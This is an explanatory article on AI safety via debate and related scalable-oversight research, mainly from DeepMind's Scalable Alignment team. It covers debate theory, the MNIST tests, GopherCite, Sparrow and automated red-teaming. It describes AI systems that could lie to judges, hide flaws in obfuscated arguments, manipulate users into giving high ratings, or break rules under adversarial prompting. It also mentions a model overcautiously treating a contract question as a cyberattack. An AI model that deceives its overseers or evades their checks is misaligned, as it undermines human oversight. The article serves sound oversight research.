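# The AI debate research agenda of DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team

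## The 2018 proposal and its relation to amplification and recursive reward modeling

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue before a judge, and exactly one of them wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Irving then pursued it at DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment team from about 2019 to 2023.

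The proposal addresses a weakness in how developers teach a model things that nobody can write down as a formula, such as what makes an answer honest. *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of lecture slides (Irving, 2019), describes the usual method. Developers ask people many questions about what is good, train a second model, the reward predictor, to mimic their answers, and then train the AI system to score well with the predictor. People do not need to be able to do the task themselves, but they must be able to recognise good work, as a poor gymnast can still tell a graceful flip from a clumsy one.

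The method fails when people can't recognize good results. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of machine code, corporate networks, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come late. A person who scores such work is scoring how it looks. Developers may then use something they can measure instead. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warns that a system trained to raise users' reported satisfaction, as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society, may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Irving's slides include a plot in which the reward that people predict diverges from the actual reward once the AI passes human level.

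Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people give correct training feedback on AI work too hard or too long for them to check unaided. Debate is one such method. Amplification and recursive reward modeling, also proposed in 2018, are closely related to it. All three use AI systems to help people supervise AI systems.

### The debate game

The simplest version has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
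2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge, a person, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". One model can play both sides during training, like Go programs that learn by playing themselves. Because human time is limited, a second model trained to predict people's verdicts can judge most games. After training, users can stop at rule 2 and take the answer, since training has rewarded opening answers that hold up under the opponent's criticism.

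In a debate about where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, because a judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and sure of Alaska after the third. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer.

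The proposed debates differ from courtroom arguments and school debating contests. Nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters may defend the same true answer. A debater also wins by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the others stand. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would find this rule unintuitive.

The 2018 proposal depends on what it calls the central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. If the claim holds, the hope is that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training must also find such an equilibrium and stay there, which it might not do. Both debaters could learn to be honest, lose the skill of exposing lies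 through lack of practice, and then one could start winning by lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, treats these steps separately. Developers must show that a system has become good at the debate game, and also that being good at it implies being mostly honest.

A short debate can settle a large question because opponents choose which arguments the judge sees. Everything that either debater could say at each turn forms the branches of a tree. The full reason why an answer is right is the whole tree, which no judge could read. A debate follows one path through it, and at each turn Bob picks the reply most damaging to Alice, and Alice does the same to him. If her answer survives the strongest attack available, the weaker attacks on the other branches would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur Go player cannot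 assess a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

That inference depends heavily on the debaters' strength. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of a single black swan somewhere in the world. Alice says that there are none, and Bob is too weak to find it, so Alice wins with a false answer. His slides from the following month list five ways of training around the problem, most with a drawback noted, followed by a slide whose only entry is "Something else?"

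### From P to PSPACE

To make the argument about paths exact, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which questions such a judge can settle with the debaters' help.

Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater offers a solution *x* and H merely checks it, the pair can settle the questions in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to verify. A route that visits every town on a map exactly once is an example. Add an opponent and the question becomes whether there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, H still sides with Alice:

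∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Here *q* is the question. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves up one level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with that size, even if solving them takes exponential time. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps, provided each state of the process is short enough to write down.

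According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The two-line proof uses the standard textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as an alternating chain of "there is" and "for every", which is already a debate. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

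Their own example is counting primes, shown here with small numbers. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but Alice says there are seven. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob says which count is false, and she has to split that half the same way. In the table, [8, 16) means the numbers from 8 up to but not including 16.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
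|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 16) | 7 | 6 | 4 in [0, 8), 3 in [8, 16) | [8, 16) |
| [8, 16) | 3 | 2 | 1 in [8, 12), 2 in [12, 16) | [12, 16) |
| [12, 16) | 2 | 1 | 1 in [12, 14), 1 in [14, 16) | [14, 16) |
| [14, 16) | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then tests one number. Fifteen is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but when a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob would have picked that half each round until one number was left. Doubling the range adds one round. A hundred rounds are enough for all numbers of up to 100 bits, about 10³⁰ of them, and the judge still only has to do addition and a single primality test.

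Bob, however, needs the true counts to know which half contains the lie, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cited takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n*-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ at 100 bits. The example therefore relies on the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later named this assumption as the main limit on the original framework. It also leaves the framework open to obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

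Halving is also inefficient for statistical questions. Under the same protocol, a debate about the average height of seven billion people needs about 33 rounds. In his slides, Irving proposes a game in which Alice names a figure, one person is drawn at random, and she loses points equal to the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best move is to give the true mean immediately. He had no comparably simple solution for a rain forecast based on intuition about past weather, a kind of judgment that ordinary machine learning makes all the time.

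### A first test on handwritten digits

In 2018 language models were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues tested the debate game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. This limited judge stood in for a person who can follow a few arguments but not all of them.

The judge was a neural network that the team first trained to name a digit from six randomly chosen lit pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a second judge trained on four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. The team then froze the judge. Training it together with the debaters would have required giving it the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both declared their digit in advance and took turns revealing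 one pixel each, and the debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. The debaters were untrained search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before every move.

For each image, the team played a separate game against each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest side if any lie succeeded. By this measure, the honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to name a digit beforehand and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. In that setting, with four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest side won on only 51.0% of images. Commitment helps the honest side because the honest debater can pick pixels that rule out the one claimed digit, whereas an uncommitted liar can switch to another digit partway through the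 game.

The MNIST experiment provides no evidence about how people judge debates. The debaters could only reveal pixels, so they could not make false claims as they could in a debate using sentences. The judge had no prior beliefs for a debater to appeal to, so the experiment did not test the standing objection that human bias would distort judgments. The debaters knew more than the judge, but the proposal is meant for debaters that think better than the judge. They also played almost perfectly, which a trained model might not do.

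The team built a website where people could play the two debaters and the judge. The debaters argued in words over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one true pixel. In the team's informal games, the honest debater usually won. According to OpenAI's blog post, also called *AI safety via debate* (2018), the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because making up a detailed lie is hard.

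### Amplification

Debate grew out of amplification, an earlier idea of Christiano's. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had been imagining a model to explain hard answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on without end. Then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed how much search could achieve in a zero-sum game. The endless series of models became a zero-sum game if each model's job was to find flaws in the previous model's explanation.

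Amplification trains a model on answers that a person builds from the model's own answers to subquestions. When a question is too hard for the person to answer alone, they ask the model smaller questions one at a time, then use the replies to write an answer. The model learns to give that answer directly. At first the model's replies are meaningless, so the person works without them and can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too.

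Irving and colleagues described the system as three modules. The answerer answers a question, the questioner breaks a question into subquestions, and the checker uses the question, the subquestions and their answers to produce the final answer. The questioner and checker imitate a person to save human time, while the answerer is the module developers want to keep. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-written program broke up the problems, and Christiano and colleagues said the experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose real tasks.

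Debate and amplification are equally strong in theory because they correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to the questions that adversarial games of polynomial length can settle, and amplification to those that recursion of polynomial depth can settle. For example, amplification splits "How many primes are below 16?" into the same question about each half of the range, and keeps halving until each question is about a single number. The full tree has 31 questions, 16 of them about single numbers. The debate in the table covers only five of the 31. In amplification the checker has to rely on every subanswer, while in debate a debater points to the subanswer most likely to be false and the game follows only that one. If a strong debater never finds a false subanswer, the checker can accept the whole tree.

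Debate and amplification differ in who thinks of the subquestions. In amplification, the person does, or a model imitating the person, so a question that never occurs to them goes unasked. Irving's example was a group of people assessing a job applicant. None of them wants to be racist, but none thinks to ask whether the applicant's name is influencing them, so bias enters at every step. In debate, a debater could raise the issue of the name in a single sentence.

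Debate's advantage over amplification grows with the number of subquestions that might matter. Suppose there are a thousand vacation spots and the judge can compare any two. Debate needs two statements, one naming a place and one naming a better place if there is one. Amplification by pairwise comparison needs a knockout tournament about ten rounds deep. Irving also expected debate to be easier for people, since someone else points out the counterarguments. He doubted that people could be trained to reliably break a question into a complete set of subquestions themselves.

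Irving and colleagues noted that the gap closes if developers train the questioner as an opponent of the answerer, rewarding it for exposing inconsistencies, though amplification then adopts debate's main feature. Plain amplification also has advantages. It stays closer to what people actually do, and, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion. In a debate, the replies come from a player trained to defend one answer to the main question.

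### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published their paper in November 2018, while Irving was still at OpenAI. They use "reward modeling" to mean learning a reward from human feedback and training a system to earn it. In the recursive version, developers first train an assistant this way on a task simple enough for people to judge. The assistant then helps people evaluate a second system on a harder task, the second system helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

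The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues supported this assumption by citing the widespread belief that P and NP differ, meaning that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They conceded that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question, and suggested also asking for an explanation.

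"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" illustrates recursive reward modeling with a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft in full would make feedback too slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. A person then uses these reports to score the novel. The person has to decide which aspects to ask about and must not leave any out, because the writing system may drift on any aspect that nobody checks. The questioner in amplification faces the same problem.

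The person would have less to do on the same task under debate. Two systems would each write a novel and then argue over whose is better, quoting short passages, and the person would judge the argument without reading either book. Irving gave the example of a 300-page book on ethics with a malicious argument buried in the middle, where the rival system would only need to point to the page. The person would have the most to do under amplification, because they would have to break the writing itself into questions about the plot, the characters and each chapter, and then assemble a novel from the answers.

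Leike and colleagues classed their method as a form of amplification that uses a learned reward in place of imitation. In the imitation form, a model copies an expert's reasoning step by step. They wrote that this is meant to produce systems that people can understand and trust better, but that it might not compete economically because it depends on how good the expert's reasoning is. Their own method requires people to judge only results, and comments on the reasoning are optional. They did not know whether small errors in an early assistant would grow or die out along the chain of assistants.

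"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" lists debate as a separate alternative to recursive reward modeling, but borrows the ladder of complexity classes from the debate proposal. One system proposes a novel, another responds with an assessment, and each further assistant adds a quantifier, either "there is" or "for every". The paper also allows that the systems in the chain could be copies of one model playing against each other, which makes the two methods very similar. It raises two questions about debate: whether truth keeps its advantage where facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

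Irving's team at DeepMind came to interpret the proposal loosely. In a 2022 DeepMind hiring post, Rohin Shah and Irving wrote that the right interpretation of debate is "agents should critique themselves". They expected the final scheme to differ from the pure debate game in many ways, and counted the team's papers on language models as steps towards that scheme.

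## What the DeepMind team built with language models, 2019 to 2023

Irving was still at OpenAI in April 2019 and moved to DeepMind later that year. He wanted to run debates in ordinary language, but the models of 2018 were too weak for that. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that around the time he joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, had tried and failed to train a language model on human feedback.

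DeepMind's models were far stronger. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its successor, Chinchilla, performed better at a quarter of the size. Irving explained his focus on language in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a July 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP. People express what they want in words, so he expected that getting an AI system to do what people want would require language, whatever the system's task. His team also had fewer things to build if the task itself was in language.

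### Two teams and a plan

DeepMind's May 2022 hiring post describes two teams. The Alignment team looked for new approaches. It ran many small projects at once and used conceptual arguments to check whether an idea could work for much stronger systems. This was quick but gave the team less empirical feedback. Irving's Scalable Alignment team ran a few larger projects, which tried the most promising approaches on the strongest models available. Its goal was to make capable systems do what people want even when people find it hard to know what that is. It was hiring cognitive scientists as well as engineers because it also had to study the human judges.

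The team's plan started from the usual way of building an assistant, which is to train a model to predict internet text and then adjust it using human judgments. Shah and Irving listed three ways this could go wrong and proposed a remedy for each, but they thought no single remedy would be enough.

| What could go wrong | Remedy | Why the remedy is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| People misjudge the work because they miss subtle errors, reason with bias or lack context | Help people supervise: models explain themselves, cite evidence and argue against their own mistakes | A model could choose its answer first and invent a justification afterwards |
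| The model's reasoning is hidden | Make explanations match the reasoning that really produced the answer | The full reasoning could fill terabytes, far more than a person can read |
| A model that reasons well in one situation fails in another | Search for failures that do not occur in normal use | Without good judgments and honest explanations, nobody can say what counts as a failure |

Debate was the post's example of how to help people supervise. Shah and Irving used "agents should critique themselves" to cover any arrangement in which models criticise models. The judge might also use interpretability tools to look inside a debater, if researchers develop good ones. A debater might also ask its opponent what it would have said in other circumstances. Irving told AXRP that he was still pretty confident that future models would critique themselves, but less confident about the rest of the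 scheme.

### Quotations that a judge can check

Every debate has to end in something the judge can verify, such as the single number in the prime-counting example. A debate about the world has to end in a fact, and the facts every judge already knows are not enough to settle most such debates.

At OpenAI, Irving had tried to avoid this problem by working on summaries, on the assumption that a judge could check a summary against the article alone. This turned out to be false, because a good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and many summaries in one dataset converted currencies using figures from other web pages. The DeepMind team therefore built a system that could look things up.

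*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a system that sends a question to Google Search, reads the pages that come back, and writes a short answer followed by a passage from one of them. While the model is quoting, the software allows only text that appears in the page, so the quotation is always genuine. Paid raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The team used about 33,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts raters' preferences. GopherCite could then write up to 64 answers to a question and return the one the reward model scored highest.

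Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence that human annotators had picked. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum that asks for simple explanations, the figure was 67%. GopherCite could also decline to answer when the predicted score was low. Skipping 30% of the questions raised the figures to over 90% on the factual questions and over 80% on the Reddit questions.

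A genuine quotation can still support a false answer. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters accepted 59.3% of its answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Requiring a quotation encourages such answers, because few web pages state that the drink does not make wings grow, so there is little to quote in support of the true answer.

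Cherry-picking is harder to spot, because a model may cite a real study and leave out several others that failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues suggested adding an opponent, as in debate, to search for quotations against the claim. An opponent would also help with claims that no short passage can prove, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. The judge could accept that claim if the opponent failed to name a president who was. Statistical claims, such as how many Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam", would need a stronger method.

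GopherCite had no such opponent. It also did nothing to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer, so the model could still invent justifications. Irving replied on AXRP that the model at least reads the page before it answers, so people know where it got its material. He planned to add more quotations and an adversary later.

### Rules for judging a conversation

The team's next system, Sparrow, was a chatbot built on Chinchilla that answered factual questions and cited web pages, as GopherCite had. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings, and asked raters about individual rules rather than whether a conversation was harmful in general. In one task, raters chose the best of several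 replies. In another, they received a single rule and tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it. The team trained one reward model on each kind of judgment and then trained Sparrow to score well on both.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. When it cited evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Raters also agreed with each other more when they judged specific rules than when they judged harm in general (0.53 versus 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This consistency is useful for debate, which depends on the judge's verdict, but a person can keep only a handful of rules in mind. Irving expected rating instructions to grow so long that a model would have to quote the relevant passage to the rater.

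On ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, training raised Sparrow's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is an even balance and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. A judge who sees one conversation at a time cannot detect a shift like that.

In 2026 Irving described another failure, in a version of Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems while still behaving well on factual questions. He gave this as one reason he doubts that good behaviour will spread to new kinds of task by itself. His interviewer suggested that stronger models would generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but said that a current model had recently treated his question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

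Glaese and colleagues chose to work on dialogue partly as practice for using it to supervise other systems. In an example from their own discussions, a user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, ideally someone kind like Sparrow, and Sparrow had replied that it was clearly not a male. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it had not. A third noticed that Sparrow had failed to make clear that it has no gender. Glaese and colleagues argued that people need this kind of back-and-forth to judge subtle cases correctly, and that capable models could supply the corrections. They expected that the models would need to work with the judge to clear up misunderstandings, as well as point out each other's mistakes.

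### Machine search for failures

People who test a chatbot by hand find only the failures they think to look for. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had Gopher do the testing. They gave it the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and had it generate 500,000 questions. They put these to a chatbot that was also based on Gopher, and a smaller model flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

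Perez and colleagues then rewarded the questioner for provoking offensive replies, and the most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A milder version's questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human testers. The researchers could also use the method to look for particular faults. For example, they found that 1,709 replies to the original questions repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data.

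Irving called this a very primitive example of the self-play that debate needs. One model learned to expose another's faults, but the other did not learn to defend itself. Both were Gopher, so the attacker was as capable as its target. The model that flagged replies did not have to be very accurate, because people could check the flagged replies and discard the false alarms. But they would never see the failures it missed.

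### Feedback on reasoning, and when to ask a person

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and a judge who rewards only correct answers will reward the bad reasoning too. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues measured how often this happens on grade-school mathematics problems. Irving was a co-author, although the hiring post had listed a project of this kind under the Alignment team.

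Uesato and colleagues trained some models only on whether the final number was right, and others on the steps of solutions written by people. Without reward models, the two methods gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% contained a wrong step when training had used only final answers, compared with 11.4% when it had used the written steps. Adding reward models brought the best system down to 12.7% wrong answers, with a wrong step in 3.4% of its solutions that reached the right answer. The reasoning figures are rough, because they rest on 200 problems per system and the raters often disagreed. The 3.4% could be as low as 0 or as high as 6.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to object for a solution to count as faulty.

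Unexpectedly, the outputs of a reward model trained only on final-answer labels matched people's judgments of the steps more closely than they matched those labels. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to their dataset. If it held more widely, developers would need fewer expensive judgments of individual steps. Even if every step in a solution is correct, the model may not have reached its answer by those steps.

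In debate, a model that stands in for the human judge should ideally flag cases where its judgement is uncertain, so that a person can decide them. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained several reward models from the same language model, changing only the starting values of the last layer, and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Using this measure to choose which comparisons to show people worked no better than choosing at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to error.

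Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models were too similar. Training several complete language models would give more variety but take a great deal of memory. Irving estimated that even ten copies of a fifth of Chinchilla's parameters would need well over 200 gigabytes. The reward models' overall confidence was accurate, but they could not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. A coin has even odds both before it is tossed and after it has landed under someone's hand, but there is an answer to learn only once it has landed. Asking a person is worthwhile only when the uncertainty is due to missing knowledge.

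### The debate system that the team had not built

In July 2022 Irving told AXRP that he still had not implemented the full system, in which models debate over many rounds. The team had worked on parts of it but had not shared them, and he said most of the major uncertainties remained.

Irving had already changed his mind about keeping the judge silent until the verdict. He now thought this was obviously wrong, because judges need to ask for clarification and to say what they currently think in case they have misunderstood. He hoped debaters would learn to invite this feedback without a special rule, since a debater who believes she is winning may discover by asking that the judge has misunderstood, and can then correct the mistake before the verdict. The host, Daniel Filan, worried that a debater could use the judge's answers to manipulate them. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe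 with a malicious debater whose only weakness was a poor understanding of the judge, so the game itself had to make honesty the winning strategy.

In 2026 he described a more basic problem to 80,000 Hours. When models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines and the argument breaks down after a few turns, while people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He said this happens because the models are not yet good enough. Similarly, he said developers took until 2024 to train models that reason at length because such a model has to correct its own errors well enough to keep going without losing accuracy. If the same is true of debate, longer debates should become possible as models improve. The weakness is also fairly specific, since in the same interview he called the models of June 2026 "incredibly good at software engineering". He concluded that experiments with current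 models may reveal little about debates between superhuman ones.

Irving also acknowledged in 2022 that this research could make AI more dangerous. A method that turns a little human feedback into good performance on hard tasks makes models more capable, and could bring about artificial general intelligence sooner. He defended the work by arguing that people's ability to understand and oversee AI has to keep pace with its power. Honest explanations would not be enough if they were too long or complicated for people to check. By 2026 he was concerned that companies would refine their oversight methods by trial and error and use them to push models well past human level, without knowing that they had chosen methods that fail to keep those models aligned.

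### After 2023

Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. He told 80,000 Hours that he had joined mainly to influence policy and that he later left for family reasons. By 2026 he was co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, formerly called Sequent, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligent AI. Its six initial research areas are scalable oversight, learning theory, complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. Resolution concentrates on theory because Irving thinks the large AI companies do hardly any. Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team has continued to experiment with debate.

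## Obfuscated arguments and the 2023 proof

The theorem behind debate assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and others noticed early on that weaker debaters might fail to find a lie, but they did not know how often this would happen when people argued in ordinary language. In 2019 Irving and his colleague Amanda Askell called for social scientists to test debate with people in every role, which did not require better language models. Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran such experiments at OpenAI with Christiano. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they had fixed several flaws in the rules and then found one they could not fix.

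### Physics debates between people

In each debate, one person defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one. The problems involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, were often careless, so Barnes and Christiano added a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would be too hard for them to solve alone.

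One flaw was that dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and Christiano responded by dividing the debate into rounds. Each debater stated a set of claims and could object to the opponent's. One disputed claim then became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, or questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot see the rest of the debate. Suppose Alice uses a vague term in round two and Bob attacks it in round six. Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved in round two, what the term meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument Bob is attacking, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. A dishonest Alice must either settle every detail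 in advance, which gives Bob a definite claim to attack, or risk contradicting herself. People cannot be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement.

In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

### The flaw that neither debater can find

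Barnes and Christiano illustrated the remaining problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

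1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot say which. If she could reliably tell, she could narrow the range step by step and factor the number. She can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof.

The judge therefore sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is honest or not. In both cases, one side says that a long argument is probably sound, and the other says that it probably contains an error but cannot point to it. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one. The judge can tell them apart only by checking a large share of the steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

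Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain that errors in her proof are much easier to find than factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Even the honest ones had about 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. The widest disagreement about a single claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

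They also gave a general recipe for such arguments. A debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. (In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.) The debater can then defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, and a debater who cannot tell whether the chosen statements are true has no idea which.

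The experiments showed that people can build these arguments, but did not establish how hard the flaws are to find, because Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for them. In 2025 Barnes wrote that the honest debaters may also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Amplification has the same problem. A person may break a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer correctly. According to a reply beneath *Debate update*, developers cannot always tell the resulting wrong answer from a right one built on good subquestions without working through the whole tree of questions.

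### Doubly-efficient debate

In November 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind replied with doubly-efficient debate, a protocol in which the honest debater needs only feasible computation and the judge far less. They measured three costs:

- **Debaters' time:** the number of steps the honest debater needs to win, which should be little more than it takes to solve the problem.
- **Judge's time:** the number of steps the judge needs to reach a verdict, which should be far smaller.
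- **Human queries:** the number of questions the judge puts to people, which should not grow with the length of the task.

The honest debater must be able to win within this budget even against an opponent with unlimited time. This requirement is a precise version of the 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as a black box that anyone can ask yes-or-no questions, but whose reasoning nobody can inspect. This rules out the best-known ways of checking a powerful computer with a weak one. Those methods need only one prover, a system that tries to convince the judge, but they require the exact code of the computation, and nobody can write down the code of human judgment. The main theorems behind them are false when the computation includes a black box. Debate adds a second, competing prover, which makes efficient checking possible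 again. When the debaters need an answer from the black box, they predict what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

The simplest protocol has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that led to her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks it, asking people at most one question.

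If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If every step is right, he has no error to show the judge. For a task of a million steps, each debater does roughly a million steps of work, and the judge checks only one.

The judge also needs to inspect very few bits of the debate, according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). For a computation with a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the gate Bob has named and three to check it. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscation.

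In the 2018 proposal, users could simply take the opening answer once training was over. Doubly-efficient debate instead has the two models keep running the protocol after training, without human feedback, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### When human judgments vary

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a second version of their debate protocol to allow for this. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives the model a plan: find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the remaining results statistically.

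Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, so Alice has to state the probability that a person would say it does. Suppose she says 75% and drops the study. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob does not object, the debaters draw the answer at random using Alice's probability, and continue. Each contributes a random number, and the draw uses their sum, so neither can control the result alone.

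Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long task, so the proof includes a stability condition with a constant K. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability that the whole task ends in "yes" must shift by less than K × δ. With K = 1, shifting every judgment by one percentage point moves the final probability by less than one point. A plan that ends in "yes" only if raters approve all 100 studies is much less stable. Lowering each approval rate from 100% to 99% cuts the chance of "yes" from 100% to about 37%, so K must be above 63.

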